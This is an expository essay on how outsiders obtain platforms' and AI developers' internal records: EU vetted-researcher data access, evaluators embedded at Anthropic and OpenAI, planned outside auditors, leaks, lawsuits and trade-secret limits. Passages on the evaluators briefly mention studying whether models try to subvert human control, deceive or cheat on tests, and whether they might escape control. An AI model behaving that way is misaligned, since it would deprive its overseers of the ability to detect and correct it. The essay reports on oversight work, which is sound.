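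Since 29 October 2025, researchers have been able to apply for data that platforms don't publish, to study questions they choose themselves. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. They must also show that they need the data to study systemic risks or a platform's measures against them. The regulator in the country where the platform is based then has 80 working days to either send the platform a formal request or explain its refusal.

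Platforms should publish catalogues of the data they hold. They focus on the risks in the company's own assessment, but researchers may ask for other data. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request if, for instance, the data don't exist. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency explains that commercial secrecy isn't automatically a reason to refuse. But secrecy can lead to stricter conditions. For example, the regulator could require researchers to work inside a secure system and take no data away.

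In principle this is the best route, because the company neither chooses the question nor pays for the work of answering it. The route also seems to cover severity tables and review capacity, since they help show whether a platform's measures against a risk are adequate. However, it has been hard to use.

Goanta and Iamnitchi, in *If at first you don’t succeed*, describe an application that their team made on the day the portal opened. They wanted to study paid political content on TikTok, starting from Romania's 2024 presidential election. Along with posts, they asked for content that users had reported and for TikTok's internal guidelines on enforcing its rules, which could have revealed some of its priorities. On 19 February 2026 the Irish regulator rejected the application on five of seven counts. It found that the team had not:

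- proved that its members qualified as vetted researchers
- explained well enough that they were independent of commercial interests
- shown that they could meet the security and confidentiality requirements
- justified the data and time periods they wanted
- explained what they would publish, given data protection concerns

The team failed to prove its members' status because its documents were in a language that isn't official in Ireland. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame and now advise applicants to treat the process as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers from the start. None of the five reasons was that researchers can't have enforcement guidelines, so a better-prepared team might still get them. But a support group for victims of abuse probably isn't a research organisation and may have no lawyers, so it would have to find a university willing to apply.

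By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications and were assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most sought data from social media platforms, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising and AI features. Officials met the platforms that day to help launch the first requests for data, nearly seven months after applications opened. Regulators must list on the public portal every request they send to a platform, so anyone can check which ones go ahead.

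Even a research team that gets access to the records will have trouble letting others verify its work, because its contract will normally forbid it to share the data. Readers would have to trust the researchers instead of the company, which is an improvement but not the same as seeing the records.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outsiders who want to see an AI developer's internal records mostly depend on its consent. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun doing this with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

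Anthropic has given six METR employees equipment, a workspace and access to its internal tools. It can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR used its right to disclose the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know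 roughly what is missing but have to trust METR for much of the argument.

Redactions are sometimes lighter. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risks from AI agents they used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

Access to unpublished records can also help outsiders dispute whether a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August risk report, along with other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That would have been much harder to argue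 from the public report alone. An evaluator with similar access to a moderation queue or a patching team could check thresholds there too.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators on 16 November.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Notable term |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
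| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks, with a fuller assessment planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

These terms are narrower than OpenAI had promised. Chief executive Sam Altman had spoken of "employee level" access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, also says Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they can see more than the agreed material.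 Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

OpenAI can ask evaluators to remove confidential information and to delay publication. It has agreed not to ask one evaluator, Apollo Research, to cut a finding merely because it is unflattering. But Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential.

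Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, a restriction that especially hinders research on priorities. If that includes a shelved model such as GPT-6.1 Astra, Transluce couldn't publish a comparison of it with the model OpenAI released instead. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over releases can read them.

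None of the four evaluators has announced a study of how OpenAI decides which failures to fix first. Their projects focus on deception and subversion, which are serious dangers and suit the evaluators' expertise. But readers will learn little from these projects about how the company weighs bad advice about disability benefits against, say, a fault in its coding product.

Companies pay some of their outside evaluators but not others. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access and free use of their models (METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*). Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while conceding that pooled or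 government funding would be better. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic also keeps the right to review and approve reports by firms that are new to the work.

Even an unpaid evaluator needs the company to invite it back. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) notes that experts worry about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Readers have some protection if the evaluator publishes the limits of its access, as METR has done and Transluce plans to do, because a company that keeps refusing requests will look as if it has something to hide.

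### The auditors due by 31 December

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which all signed an accord with the White House in September, have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. The deadline was set at a meeting on 3 December. Faisal (2026) explains in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that by the deadline each company must also have an internal team to monitor the safety of its AI models, and the auditor is to do the same from outside. The accord is nonbinding, and companies face no penalty for missing the date.

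The companies have until January to set standards for their internal controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), so they may hire auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check against. Until then, the contract between company and auditor will probably determine what the auditor checks against, and a company could write a very narrow contract.

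Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because companies don't make standardised safety claims that someone could cleanly verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. This is a strong objection to audits of the largest risks but a much weaker one to audits of triage, since an auditor could check today how many reports of a given severity a company received, how long each one waited and who changed a threshold.

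The phrase "monitoring the safety of AI models" probably doesn't cover how companies rank risks, at least outside AI development. Meta's auditor would have no obvious reason to ask for the severity table behind Facebook's review queue or the rules for banning advertisers. For AI models, the phrase is broad enough to cover everyday harms as well as catastrophes, but a company could satisfy it by testing only for the dangers already in its safety framework.

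### Leaks and lawsuits

Whistleblowers can release records without a company's permission, and the leaks from Meta and TikTok revealed a revenue limit and a priority dashboard. But leakers usually see only their own part of a company, and they have little reason to leak a memo about a queue that works well. Employees who are loyal or frightened may leak nothing, so differences in what has leaked from each company partly reflect how willing its employees are to leak.

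People who sue can demand specific records through the court, including routine ones that a leaker would leave behind. They could ask for every change to a threshold over three years, along with the emails about it. A lawsuit may therefore produce better evidence than a leak, but only some harms reach this stage. Someone needs a legal claim, money for lawyers and a case that survives the company's early attempt to have it dismissed. Section 230 stops many American cases against platforms at that point. A harm that costs each victim a few dollars may never attract a lawyer unless thousands of them can sue together. Even when a case goes ahead, the lawyers ask for what helps them win, many cases end in settlements, and judges can keep sensitive documents sealed.

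Freedom of information laws apply to government records and can be slow to produce results. The US nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the government's voluntary framework for testing AI and reached an agreement in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. This route may still be worth trying for software flaws, because NIST is a public agency and a deployer could request the exact list of products NIST treats as a priority.

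### Which secrets are worth keeping

Companies have good reason to keep some of these records private, because offenders can exploit live thresholds and detection rules. A scammer who knew that Meta blocked small advertisers after eight fraud flags could abandon each account after seven. The argument for secrecy is much weaker for a severity table. Learning that a platform rates death threats as 20 times worse than spam doesn't help anyone send a threat, and few people would object if it led abusers to choose milder abuse. The argument also doesn't apply to thresholds that the company dropped years ago, the hours that reviewers spend on each queue or a cap on lost revenue.

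A platform could publish a hash of its current threshold files every quarter, as Anthropic does for flaws, and release the files after a year or two. Outsiders could then confirm that the platform hadn't rewritten them after a scandal.

Privacy is a good reason to withhold users' posts and the names on exception lists. A dissident whose account gets extra protection could be in danger if a government found out. But a company can publish the criteria for its list and the number of journalists, politicians and advertisers on it without identifying anybody. Independent raters can read a sample of posts inside a secure system. European regulators can already require researchers to work this way.

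Developers should keep the details of an unpatched flaw private, but they can still publish its severity rating and the date of the report, provided these don't reveal which product has the flaw. Rejected reports are harder to publish safely, because if the developer was wrong to judge a flaw harmless, publishing the report could help attackers. An independent engineer should therefore review a sample of rejected reports before anyone releases them.

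AI companies worry most about trade secrets. Reuters reports fears that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. It also reports that information a company considers crucial can be what someone needs to judge a model's risk. Hackers also target evaluators. In 2026 attackers stole a key to METR's account for public models and later probed its systems, though METR (2026) believes they got no sensitive information. METR shares the most sensitive details about unreleased models only with the researchers directly involved, who use code names (METR, 2026).

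These concerns justify protecting training methods and computing plans. They hardly apply to a list of the harms a company considers worst or a count of the people working on each, because a rival couldn't use either to build a better model. Vendors of triage tools have a stronger case for protecting the weights in their scoring formulas, since the formula may be most of what they sell. Without revealing the weights, a vendor could let an independent tester run a few thousand chosen findings through the tool and publish the resulting order.
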